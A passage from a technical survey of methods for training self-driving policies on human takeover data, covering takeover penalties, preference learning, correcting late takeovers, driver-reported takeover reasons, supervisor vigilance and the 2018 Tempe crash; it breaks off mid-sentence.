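### Charging for the takeover

Luo and colleagues drop the reward for speed. Their method, RLIF, gives −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, including the correction. Training then estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow from it:

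$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

$Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $r_t$ is the reward for that step, and $\pi(s_{t+1})$ is the action the policy would take in the next situation. The discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A higher $Q$ is better, unlike in EIL, where $Q$ was a cost.

In the ten-second log from the previous section, the policy drives for 60 steps before the takeover. If it would drive into the same takeover again and $\gamma$ is 0.9, step 60 has a value of −1, step 50 about −0.35 and step 30 about −0.04. Because the penalty shrinks gradually at earlier steps, the developer doesn't have to decide where the bad driving began, as they would with EIL. But the choice of $\gamma$, like the length of EIL's window, affects how far back the penalty reaches. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, step 30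 would have a value of about −0.74.

The steps blamed for a takeover also change as the policy improves. Once the policy learns to avoid the van from its position at step 50, the steps before it no longer lead to a takeover, and their values rise towards zero.

### When the policy can outdo its supervisor

Many people can tell when a car is being driven badly, even if they cannot drive well themselves. RLIF makes use of this: the supervisor has to take over at the right moment, but the correction does not have to be good.

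Luo and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\min\big(V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\,V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\big)+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^*$ is the score of the best possible policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the score of the supervisor's own driving, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference driving the supervisor judges the system against. In the last term, $\delta$ is how much worse than the reference the supervisor will tolerate, and $\epsilon$ is how often the trained policy acts differently from the supervisor or the reference. The corresponding limit for DAgger has only $V^*-V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum.

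Suppose the best policy scores 100, and the supervisor's driving scores 70 but they judge by a standard of 95. Without the formula's last term, the shortfall is at most 30 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF. If the supervisor's judgement is no better than their driving, RLIF has no advantage under this formula.

The team tested this on three simulated tasks, none of them driving, with programs as supervisors. One network supplied the corrections, and another decided when to take over. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

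| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

On the first two tasks, takeovers at random moments helped little, which supports the claim that the useful information is in their timing. On the hopping task, even random takeovers led to a score of 75, so something other than timing must explain much of the gain there. When Luo and colleagues made the judging network less accurate, the trained policies got worse.

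The RLIF experiments also included a human supervisor and a real robot arm. The arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time, and it learned to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts. Driving demands better timing from the supervisor, because a late takeover can end in a crash. It also puts the penalty on a step that may come several seconds after the mistake.

### The parked car

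If the only reward is a penalty for takeovers, a car that never moves can get a perfect score, depending on when the supervisor takes over. The simulated supervisors in RLIF took over whenever the policy's action was clearly worse than their own, which would include standing still for no reason. A human who takes over only when the car is in danger would not take over from a parked car.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator with a method that builds on HACO (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022). A human supervises the policy and takes over as needed. At each step of a takeover, training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the policy's. It also penalizes the policy for causing the takeover, but only on the first step, because the human is driving after that.

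The charge depends on how much the policy's action $a_S$ differs from the human's action $a_H$:

$$C=1-\frac{a_S\cdot a_H}{\|a_S\|\,\|a_H\|}$$

If each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, the penalty is 0 when the policy's and the human's pairs point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. A policy that steers right and accelerates while the human steers left and brakes receives close to the maximum penalty. If the human takes over and then does much the same as the policy, the penalty is close to 0, so an unnecessary takeover does little harm.

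When Huang and colleagues replaced the scaled penalty with a constant penalty of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay where it started and reached its destination in only 2% of test runs, compared with 85% under the scaled penalty. They suggest that badly timed takeovers caused the failure, because a constant penalty punishes good driving as heavily as bad driving when the human takes over unnecessarily.

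However, the scaled penalty compares the direction of the two actions but not their size. If the policy brakes gently and the human brakes as hard as possible, with neither steering, the penalty is zero, even though the difference could decide whether the car hits a pedestrian.

Removing the takeover penalty altogether caused the opposite problem. The car drove towards the edge of the road, and success again fell to 2%. Training had given the human's actions high values, so the policy could raise its score by getting into situations where the human would take over.

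*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty of 10 for each takeover to an ordinary driving reward. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the car earns 10 points for completing the turn, loses 10 for a collision, and at every step loses the difference between its speed and 5 metres per second. This discourages the car from staying parked, which would lose it 5 points a step. But as the paper states the reward, standing still for a fifth of a second loses as many points as a crash, which could push the car into a gap that is too small.

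Their method also reduces the influence of poor corrections, provided its value estimates are right. During training, the software replays human actions more often if their estimated value is higher than that of the policy's own choice. The comparisons between algorithms used a program trained to imitate human interventions in place of the human supervisor.

### Human time and success in MetaDrive

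Huang and colleagues compared HAIM-DRL with HACO and several other methods on simulated roads not used in training. HAIM-DRL differs from HACO mainly by adding a penalty for disrupting the traffic behind the car.

| Method | Steps of training data | Collisions during training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49,000 | – | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 36 | 4% |
| Mandlekar and colleagues' weighted corrections | 50,000 | 70 | 61% |
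| Reinforcement learning with a designed reward, no human | 1,000,000 | 2,780 | 83% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 30 | 85% |

With HAIM-DRL, the human drove for 7,759 of the 30,000 steps, in a session of about 65 minutes. With HACO, the human drove for 8,369 steps. The two methods' success rates are too close to show which is better, given that HACO's varied by 7 points between runs. Human supervision made a much larger difference to safety during training. Supervised training had about one collision for every 90 in reinforcement learning without a human.

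The comparison with imitation is less reliable. HG-DAgger's 4% is far below the 61% that Cai and colleagues measured in the same simulator with trained networks as supervisors. Huang and colleagues also ran HG-DAgger only once, and a single person supervised all their human-in-the-loop training. That person reached the destination on every drive and did better than any of the policies. After training on 8,000 steps in one town in the CARLA simulator, HAIM-DRL had a success rate of only 38% in another town.

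When the same participant took over often and briefly, the policy succeeded in 85% of test runs, compared with 39.7% when the takeovers were fewer and longer. This is probably because the method penalizes only the first step of each takeover, so a few long takeovers produce few penalties. A single run with one person is too little evidence to determine how long a takeover should be, and on a public road each extra handover could cause confusion over who is driving.

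### Giving values to actions instead of designing a reward

Proxy value propagation, a 2023 method that Peng and colleagues later adapted for real robots, assigns values directly. Whenever the human is in control, training pushes the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the policy's proposed action towards −1. All other steps get their values from the step that follows, using the equation for $Q$ above without the reward. The policy then learns to choose high-value actions.

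If the policy and the human choose the same action during a correction, the two targets pull that action's value to zero. The method therefore has the strongest effect where the policy and the human disagree, much like HACO's scaled penalty.

The 2025 version adds a term that makes the policy copy the human's actions during corrections. Peng and colleagues compared it with behavioural cloning on a delivery robot and a four-legged robot, giving both methods about 2,000 steps of data. The supervised training took about seven minutes of human attention. These are some of the success rates, each from 20 attempts:

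| Task | Behavioural cloning | Values plus copying |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight along a corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Following a person through a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

The sharp turn never occurred in training. But the comparison changes two things, since the policy with values also trained on its own mistakes. A policy trained with HG-DAgger would also learn from its own mistakes, but the robot tests didn't include that method. In MetaDrive, the 2025 version completed more drives than EIL and HACO with less help from the expert, and it also needed less help than the 2023 method. The expert was a trained network that succeeded in about 80% of its own runs.

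### Preferring the expert's action

Takeovers can also be used for preference learning, which trains a policy from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. At each step of a correction, the human's action is treated as better than the action the policy would have chosen. Designers therefore do not have to set a numerical penalty for takeovers.

Liu and colleagues use such pairs in TakeAD, with the program PDM-Lite as the expert. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds at a time when it predicts a collision or would steer very differently from the policy. They collect these takeovers on routes with the kinds of scene the policy handles worst, and discard cases where the expert crashes, leaves the route or gets stuck.

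Their loss, with the symbols simplified, is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid o)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid o)-m\big)+\log\sigma(-m)$$

In this formula:

- $a^+$ is the expert's action, and $a^-$ is the action the policy currently considers most likely.
- $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ when its sensors capture $o$.
- $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
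- $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in probability count, and $m$ is a margin. Both are 0.1.

Suppose the policy gives a probability of 60% to going straight and 5% to the expert's choice of steering left. The loss is about 0.14. If training changes these probabilities to 40% and 30%, the loss falls to about 0.015. It reaches zero when steering left becomes the most likely action, and the example then has no further effect on training. Imitation would keep raising the probability of steering left towards 100%.

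The worse action in each pair comes from the current policy, even if the car did something else at the time of the takeover. The pairs come only from the two seconds in which the expert drives, so TakeAD, like HG-DAgger, learns nothing directly from the pre-takeover window, which a penalty does cover.

Each round of TakeAD has two stages. The policy first imitates a mix of the original demonstrations and all the takeover data so far, and then trains on preferences from the newest takeovers. Liu and colleagues argue that imitation has to come first because the policy needs some ability to produce the right action before a comparison can refine it. They tested the stages separately on Bench2Drive's 220 routes:

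| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preference only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Imitation, then preference | 65.9 | 34.9% |

The combination did best, but it led preference alone by only about four routes, and the results include no measure of variation. It led imitation alone by about 11 routes, which is somewhat stronger evidence for adding preferences to imitation. Applying both stages only to the branch that outputs steering and pedal commands gave a success rate of 34.1%, compared with 33.2% for the branch that plans paths. The team suggests that short corrections suit immediate commands better than long plans.

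After four rounds, the driving score reached 71.4 and the success rate 40.8%. A fifth round brought no further gain. On a separate benchmark with hidden hazards, which TakeAD had not trained on, the score rose from 68.2 to 76.7. The open-loop error got slightly worse, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres.

After all the rounds, the policy still tended to stay put once it had stopped, so Liu and colleagues kept a rule that applies the throttle for a second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. They attribute this to the policy's inability to recognise the colour of traffic lights. The takeover triggers probably contribute too, because a car waiting at a green light isn't about to collide and may well be steering as PDM-Lite would. In that case PDM-Lite never takes over, and the policy gets no example of pulling away.

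Human supervisors would produce less consistent pairs. Fang and colleagues' CoReVLA also uses preferences, but it is closer to real supervision because its takeovers come from human drivers in a simulator.

### What each signal can teach

| | Imitating corrections | Penalising takeovers | Preferring the human's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the policy learn? | How to get out of trouble | How to stay out of trouble | Which of two actions to choose in trouble |
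| What must the supervisor do well? | Drive | Judge when driving is bad | Drive better than the policy |
| Does the pre-takeover window count? | No | Yes | Not without a human action to compare |
| Can the policy outdo the supervisor? | Rarely | Yes, if they judge better than they drive | Rarely |
| What can go wrong? | It keeps getting into trouble | It parks or avoids hard manoeuvres | It learns the supervisor's bad choices |

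Imitation can average out a supervisor's random mistakes but not habitual ones. Preference learning has a similar limit when it always treats the human's action as the better one. If a supervisor always brakes too hard for parked vans, the policy learns from each correction to prefer hard braking.

A policy trained with a penalty can find a smoother way past the van than the supervisor would, but it can't learn to meet a higher standard than the supervisor applies. RLIF gives the same score to any two policies that never cause a takeover, even if one follows other cars too closely and the supervisor doesn't mind. Kendall and colleagues also expect that a car would need a better reward than theirs to surpass human drivers. In the driving tests with a reported expert score, no policy trained on takeovers beat its expert. TakeAD scored 71.4, while its expert, PDM-Lite, scored 96.3 with the added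 advantage of perfect information about the scene.

For a car on public roads, how the policy gathers its data matters as much as this ceiling. Trial and error may cause further takeovers, and Luo and colleagues leave its safety as an open problem. A developer can instead train on preferences from stored logs and test the new policy in a simulator before it drives again. Penalties are easier to use when training takes place in a simulator from the start, because the policy can hit the van many times there while learning to leave more room.

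## Handling late, unnecessary and ambiguous takeovers

Whether developers use takeovers as corrections to copy, as penalties or as preferences, training works best when a person takes over at the right moment and for a reason the developer knows. In real logs, people often act too late, take over from a car that was driving well, or leave no record of why they acted. A policy trained to copy these logs as they are learns a different bad behavior from each of these problems.

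Suppose the supervisor in the parked van example should have taken over at second 2 but did so at second 4. The path recorded from second 2 onwards then contains two seconds of drifting right, followed by braking and turning left. Copying it teaches the policy to approach a van 32 metres ahead in the same way.

An unnecessary takeover can teach the policy to avoid a good manoeuvre. For example, the system might pull out to pass a parked van, with plenty of time before an oncoming car arrives, but a nervous driver takes over and stops. The log then contains an example of waiting behind a parked van. A method that penalises takeovers makes this worse by treating the decision to pull out as a mistake.

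If the reason for a takeover is unknown, the developer can't tell whether there was an error to correct. For example, a driver might take over to stop at a bakery, but the cameras record a clear road and a car that suddenly stops at the kerb. A policy trained on this recording may learn to stop for no reason, or to associate stopping with something else that happened to be in view.

### Moving the correction back in time

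One remedy for a late takeover is to correct the commands recorded just before it. *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this on a remote-controlled car that drove at walking speed among pedestrians on a campus. The car kept its latest camera images and commands in a fixed-length queue. When the expert took over, the software measured how far the car's command differed from the expert's and spread that error back over the queue. The team tried linear, logarithmic and exponential spreading, and linear worked best.

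Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, developed this into a method called backtracking. It assumes that the policy's action $M$ steps before the takeover was still good, and interpolates from that action to the expert's first one. If the interpolation is linear, the new label for the action $j$ steps before the takeover is

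$$\tilde a_{t-j}=a^*_t+\frac{j}{M}\big(a_{t-M}-a^*_t\big)$$

where $a^*_t$ is the expert's action at the takeover and $a_{t-M}$ is the policy's action $M$ steps earlier. Their data had four frames a second, so an $M$ of 4 covers one second. Suppose the policy was steering 0.1 to the right at the start of that second, on a scale where 1 is as far as the wheels will turn, and the expert steers 0.5 to the left on taking over. The three steps in between get labels of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.35 to the left, whatever the policy actually did.

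These interpolated labels start the correction sooner, but they don't record what a driver did. A driver who acts late has to steer harder than one who acts early, and interpolation carries some of that extra steering back to a time when a gentle correction would have been enough. Bi and colleagues list their reliance on a heuristic as a limitation.

Their second remedy makes the training target less sensitive to timing by splitting the policy into two parts. The first predicts a compressed description of the situation the car should be in a few steps later, and the second chooses the action that leads there. If the expert's takeover is half a second late, the actions recorded during that half second are wrong, but the car is back in its lane a little later, and that situation is still a good training target.

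In the CARLA simulator, the team tested look-aheads from 0.25 to 3.75 seconds, and 1.25 seconds worked best. With a very short look-ahead the policy only reacted, and with a long one its second part couldn't learn how to reach the target. The policy that combined backtracking with the two-part design drove longest between takeovers and needed the least new data. Copying all the driving, including the stretches without takeovers, stopped helping after a few rounds. The tests ignored traffic lights and stop signs. The only test on a real vehicle, a one-tenth-scale truck, used backtracking without the two-part policy.

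### Adding warnings before the takeover

Backtracking requires made-up steering for the moments before a takeover. Gao and colleagues instead train their policy on text for those moments. Their method, TakeVLA, is for vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output both text and driving actions. The model first generates text describing what it is about to do and why, then plans a path that depends on that text, so better text can lead to better driving.

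TakeVLA uses a program, PDM-Lite, as its expert. When PDM-Lite takes over to prevent a collision, TakeVLA replaces a text label such as "Decelerate to stay behind" with "Stop now to avoid a collision". It also adds a similar urgent label to each of the 20 frames (one second) before the takeover. On those earlier frames, the policy trains only on the text, because the expert wasn't driving yet. From the takeover onwards, it trains on both the text and the expert's driving.

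In a final stage called Scenario Dreaming, the policy trains in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. It produces eight alternative outputs for each scene, and software simulates the driving that results from each. Training favours the outputs that keep the car closest to the expert's path without hitting anyone.

After three rounds, TakeVLA had a driving score of 89.72 on Bench2Drive, 4.93 points above SimLingo, the model it started from. The success rate rose from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision rose by 11.76%, from 7.23 to 8.08 seconds. This is how long the car would take to hit a road user ahead if both kept their current speed, averaged over those it was closing in on. The gains after one round show what each part of the method contributes:

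| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Plus takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Plus urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Plus warnings before the takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Plus Scenario Dreaming | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The warnings added almost half a second of margin but changed the success rate by only 0.31 percentage points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 220 routes. Most of the gain in success came from the takeovers themselves. Later rounds didn't increase the margin further. The team suggests this is probably because PDM-Lite has information that the policy's single front camera can't supply.

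The method also helped with the stopped-car problem, because PDM-Lite takes over when a car is stuck in dense traffic too. When the rule that nudges a stationary car forward was switched off, 9.22% of routes timed out, compared with 12.39% for SimLingo.

Gao and colleagues got the best results when takeover data made up 20% of the training examples, and performance gradually fell as they raised the share. Twenty percent is well below the 50% that worked for robot arms, which supports the suspicion that 50% is too much for a car.

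Using a program as the expert helps TakeVLA more than it helps most methods, because the developer can tell from the trigger why the program took over and write an accurate warning for every case. The program's lateness is also predictable. In the van example, its collision trigger would fire at second 5, so the warnings would cover second 4 to second 5, when the human in the takeover log has already taken over. Human delays vary, and the study doesn't test whether a one-second window would suit them.

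### Starting real corrections earlier

Ren and colleagues' full method addresses late takeovers by human drivers in their production-car data. For each moment shortly before a takeover, their ranking network, or scorer, compares the recorded path with a set of candidate paths.

Some of the candidates are the human's own correction, moved earlier. If $p(s)$ is the car's position $s$ seconds after the chosen moment, a path shifted by $\Delta$ seconds is

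$$\tilde p(s)=p(s+\Delta)-p(\Delta)$$

The first term skips the first $\Delta$ seconds of the recording. The second term moves the rest to start at the car's current position. The team used five values of $\Delta$, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in steps of 0.5 seconds.

At the moment two seconds before a takeover, a 1.5-second shift leaves half a second of system driving in the path before the correction starts. A two-second shift starts the correction immediately. In the van example, this moment is second 2, and the 1.5-second shift starts the correction 28 metres from the van, compared with 16 metres without a shift.

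However, the van stays where it was. The shift also brings the human's return to the lane centre about 12 metres closer, so the car would start moving back before it had passed the van. Ren and colleagues show shifted paths that leave the drivable area on a right turn at night and on a sharply curved ramp. They replace any path whose starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or whose starting direction differs by more than 30 degrees. Paths that pass this check can still be impossible to follow exactly, since a car can't lose 5 metres per second instantly. The shifted paths are therefore only proposals.

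The other candidates are the policy's 32 plans and three random variants of each, which stretch or shrink the plan lengthwise and sideways. With the five shifted paths and the recorded one, this makes 134 paths for the scorer to evaluate.

The scorer learns mainly from driving outside the six-second pre-takeover window, where it is trained to pick the candidate closest to what was recorded. Inside the window, where this lesson counts for much less, a second loss lowers the score of the recorded path:

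$$\mathcal L=\log\big(1+e^{\,s_{\text{rec}}-\tilde s}\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If the recorded path scores 1.0 and the average is 0.2, the loss is 1.17. If training lowers the recorded path's score to −1.0, the loss falls to 0.26.

This loss reflects doubt about the recorded path without specifying a better one. The team also tried preference pairs, as in TakeAD, with the recorded takeover path as the preferred one. The success rate was 76.31% with these pairs, compared with 81.39% for the full method on the same scenes.

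A candidate path replaced the recorded path as the training target only if it scored more than 0.1 higher. The team then retrained only the parts of the policy that propose and select paths.

### What the shifted corrections achieved

The table breaks down the closed-loop results by situation, with the reported percentages converted into numbers of scenes.

| Situation | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
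|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Direct imitation of the recorded paths helped overall, but did worse than the deployed model on cut-ins and on passing obstacles. The difference on passing obstacles is a single scene, so it means little. For cut-ins, a plausible explanation is that people react only after the other vehicle has moved over, and the policy copies the delay. The full method succeeded in 14 more cut-in scenes than the deployed model.

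In one scene, the deployed model braked at up to about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at up to about 3.8 metres per second squared, and slowed almost to a stop.

The improvement depends heavily on the settings. With only the half-second shift, success was 75.25%, about the same as direct imitation. It was 75.93% with three shifts and rose to 81.48% with all five. Removing the random variants of the policy's plans lowered it to 73.23%, and using five variants per plan instead of three lowered it to 78.62%. Another developer would probably have to tune these settings again. The team didn't test the random variants without any shifted corrections, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the human's driving.

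Replacing more of the recorded paths did not help. The full method replaced 34.39% of them within the window. Looser replacement rules raised that share to 77.87%, but the method then succeeded in 12 fewer scenes. It also matters which paths the scorer replaces, since a scorer trained without the second loss replaced 39.81% of them but had a success rate of only 77.16%.

All these figures come from reconstructed scenes with replayed traffic, which is a particular problem for a method designed to change when the car acts. If an oncoming driver made room because of the human's correction, the replayed car still makes room when the policy does something else. The test scenes all come from takeovers, so they don't show whether ordinary driving got worse.

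Every post-training method in the comparison used the same takeover logs, and none used an equal amount of added demonstrations. The results therefore support refining takeover data before training on it, but they don't show that an hour of takeover data is more useful than an hour of demonstrations.

### Takeovers from a car that was doing fine

Developers can also look for unnecessary takeovers by letting the policy keep driving in a reconstructed scene and seeing what happens. In Ren and colleagues' test, the deployed model succeeded in 70.87% of the scenes, although every scene came from a log in which a person had taken over.

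This result doesn't show that seven in ten of those takeovers were unnecessary. The checks include collisions and invalid output, but a car can pass them and still miss its turn. The reconstruction may also differ from what happened on the road. And a driver may be right to take over even if the car would have narrowly avoided a crash. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every takeover prevented a crash.

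A check that takes less work is to compare the path the policy had planned at takeover with the path the human then drove. If they nearly match, the takeover changed little, and the developer can treat the preceding seconds as acceptable. HAIM-DRL's scaled penalty uses the same idea. If the paths differ, the developer can't tell from the comparison which was better. For example, a nervous driver who stops behind a parked van and an alert driver who stops for a child both depart from the plan.

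Ren and colleagues don't separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. But the candidates include the policy's own plans, so the scorer can rank the original plan above the human's reaction. In the nervous driver example, the training target could become a plan to pull out and pass the van.

This safeguard has a weakness because the second loss lowers the recorded path's score before every takeover, even an unjustified one. If a driver takes over for no reason and then continues normally, the scorer learns to give good driving a lower score. Using the reasons for takeovers to exclude such cases could help if those reasons are reliable.

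### Asking drivers why they took over

In late April 2026, Tesla began requiring drivers to explain every takeover from FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, which drives the car while the driver watches the road. The on-screen prompt used to disappear after a few seconds, but from version 14.3.2 it stayed until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026).

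The first options were Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Tesla soon replaced Other with Navigation because owners had no good way to report route problems. By June, the options were Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other, according to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026).

Drivers often gave answers that would mislead a developer. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes how its writer sometimes takes over to back into his parking space so that he can charge the car. He usually chose Preference, which he calls a false positive because he wasn't unhappy with the driving. Other drivers told Electrek that they tapped an option at random to clear the screen. The quickest way to clear it was to press the microphone button twice, which sent an empty voice note.

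Tesla later closed this shortcut by requiring each voice note to last at least three seconds. As Infobae points out, this made choosing an option faster than recording a note. The change may have made the data worse, because a developer can recognise an empty voice note as a missing answer but can't easily tell a random choice from a real one.

Some owners were so annoyed that they marked every takeover as Critical, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). False reports do the most harm in a rare category. Suppose 20 of 1,000 takeovers are truly critical and drivers report all of them correctly. If drivers also mark 5% of the other 980 as critical, they add 49 false reports, and only 29% of the critical reports are correct. A developer who gave extra weight to clips marked critical would mostly be emphasising ordinary takeovers.

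Fleet-wide totals can still help a company decide what to build, even if some of the answers behind them are wrong. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, named parking problems as the top reason for takeovers and announced that FSD would be able to copy owners' parking habits at places they often visit. But the total can't separate cars that park badly from owners who would rather back in, a distinction that a training label for a single clip has to make.

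Tesla removed the menu in version 15, and Teslarati could not establish why. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla released the new version to a first wave of customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release for December. Tesla claims that the version's new vision network improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. It hasn't defined the term "critical intervention", so it is unclear whether drivers' menu choices affected that figure.

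### Inferring the reason from the log

Software can instead try to work out why a disengagement happened. *DRARL* (2025) looks for a reason that involves the driving policy. If it finds none, it classes the disengagement as "casual" and leaves the policy unchanged. If it finds one, it trains the policy in an imagined environment built around that reason, because a real case often occurs only once, which is too little to train on.

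In tests on disengagements from real robotaxis, the method identified policy-related reasons accurately, and the policy learned to handle the original cases and similar ones. Ren and colleagues caution that improvements in simulated scenes may not fully carry over to real cars. The method can also infer the wrong reason when the software can't recognise the true one. It may then class a takeover as casual when there was a real fault, so it is worth having a person review a sample of the takeovers classed as casual.

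If the reason for a takeover remains unknown, a cautious developer can leave the pre-takeover window out of training, as Sirius does, and keep the human driving that follows as an ordinary demonstration. The route instruction may need changing before that driving is used. If the planned route went straight on but the driver turned off to visit a bakery, the instruction in the training example should match the turn. Otherwise, the policy learns to ignore its route.

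Once the hazard has passed, paid safety drivers can avoid much of this uncertainty by saying aloud why they took over. For car owners, Electrek recommends a prompt with a dismiss button and a reasonable time limit. That would produce fewer answers, but when a driver dismissed the prompt, the developer could record the reason as unknown instead of training on one the driver picked at random.

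## Accounting for the supervisor's attention, safety and time

Every method of training on takeovers assumes that the supervisor was watching the road. People are bad at watching attentively for long, even though it looks easier than driving because the car steers and brakes. The hours supervisors spend watching are also the main resource needed to collect corrections.

### Driving compared with watching

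A person driving a demonstration must keep watching the road to stay in the lane. A supervisor can look away for much longer without consequence, as long as the system makes no mistake. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, describe this as a switch from operator to supervisor and note that too little mental workload, like too much, can harm vigilance.

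In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. In a later simulator study at Rice and Texas Tech universities, drivers' ability to react to hazards the automation missed fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019).

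Researchers explain this decline in different ways. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasize monotony, since the supervisor has almost nothing to do. But Greenlee and colleagues' participants found the watching demanding and stressful. If a developer gives supervisors a small extra task, such as labelling events, it might keep a bored supervisor alert, but it could overload one who is already straining to concentrate.

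The decline also appears on real roads. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, measured drivers' responses to a detection task in cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. Performance worsened over time in both manual and partially automated driving, but more so when the car was steering and controlling its speed. The exact percentages from simulators are less dependable. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic laboratory effect and the tasks in published driving studies, and major differences between simulator and road experiments.

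### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a critical event. The average times vary widely between studies. The average was 0.87 seconds in a study where people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in one where a countdown gave them a minute.

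In an earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, the average response time was 2.96 seconds. In the parked van example, a supervisor who needed that long to respond to the drift at second 2 would take the wheel about 8 metres from the van.

People took over faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had a device in their hand or a visual task to do. They were faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual alert or no alert. This last finding is a problem for collecting corrections, because a policy drifting towards a van usually doesn't detect its own error and so gives no alert.

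Takeover times varied more in conditions where the average takeover was slower. A developer who shifts late corrections earlier by a fixed amount will therefore be least accurate where the delays are longest. Almost all the studies used simulators, and the analysis measured only how soon people took over, not how well they then drove. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that averages hide the slowest people, who are the ones likely to crash.

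Most takeovers on ordinary trips aren't emergencies. Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* (2026) summarises a 2023 field study of drivers using Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. The takeovers happened mostly on highways and often on curves. When drivers braked at normal highway speed, they were typically preparing for an exit or another foreseeable slow stretch. Sudden swerves to the right, evasive manoeuvres and accelerations mostly followed unwanted system behaviour behind a slow car, such as hard braking. The driver's first movement is therefore a rough clue to whether there was an error to learn from.

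### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows what can happen when a system relies on a supervisor who is not paying attention.

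The car was approaching at 45 miles per hour when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time it switched. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then held back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. By then the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

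The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

The operator was looking down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened during an earlier loop, on the same stretch of road as the crash. She had covered the route 73 times with the system driving, and had last taken over 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Improving the policy can therefore make its supervisor less attentive.

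The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted the company:

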